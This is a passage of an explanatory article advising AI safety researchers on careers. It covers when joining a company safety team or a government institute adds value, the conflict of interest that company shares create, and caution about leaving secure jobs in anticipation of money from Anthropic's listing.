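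Joining a late entrant makes most sense if the job would otherwise stay empty or the work requires access that outsiders lack. A company's safety team can study unreleased models, but it may have several excellent applicants for each post, in which case a new hire adds only as much as they exceed the next candidate. A government institute that struggles to keep its staff may gain more from a new recruit. A researcher who wants to criticise the companies or campaign for a pause has reason to hesitate before joining one, because shares in the company would give them a financial reason to keep quiet.

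People should be more cautious about irreversible career moves than about grants. A commenter in the debate over Anthropic's listing recalled that many people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX money became available, and guessed that perhaps hundreds made costly decisions they later regretted. An Anthropic employee in the same debate warned against treating the listing as certain. It has since gone ahead, but most employees' shares are still locked up. A researcher with a secure job could apply for grants now and resign only after receiving enough money for at least a year's work.
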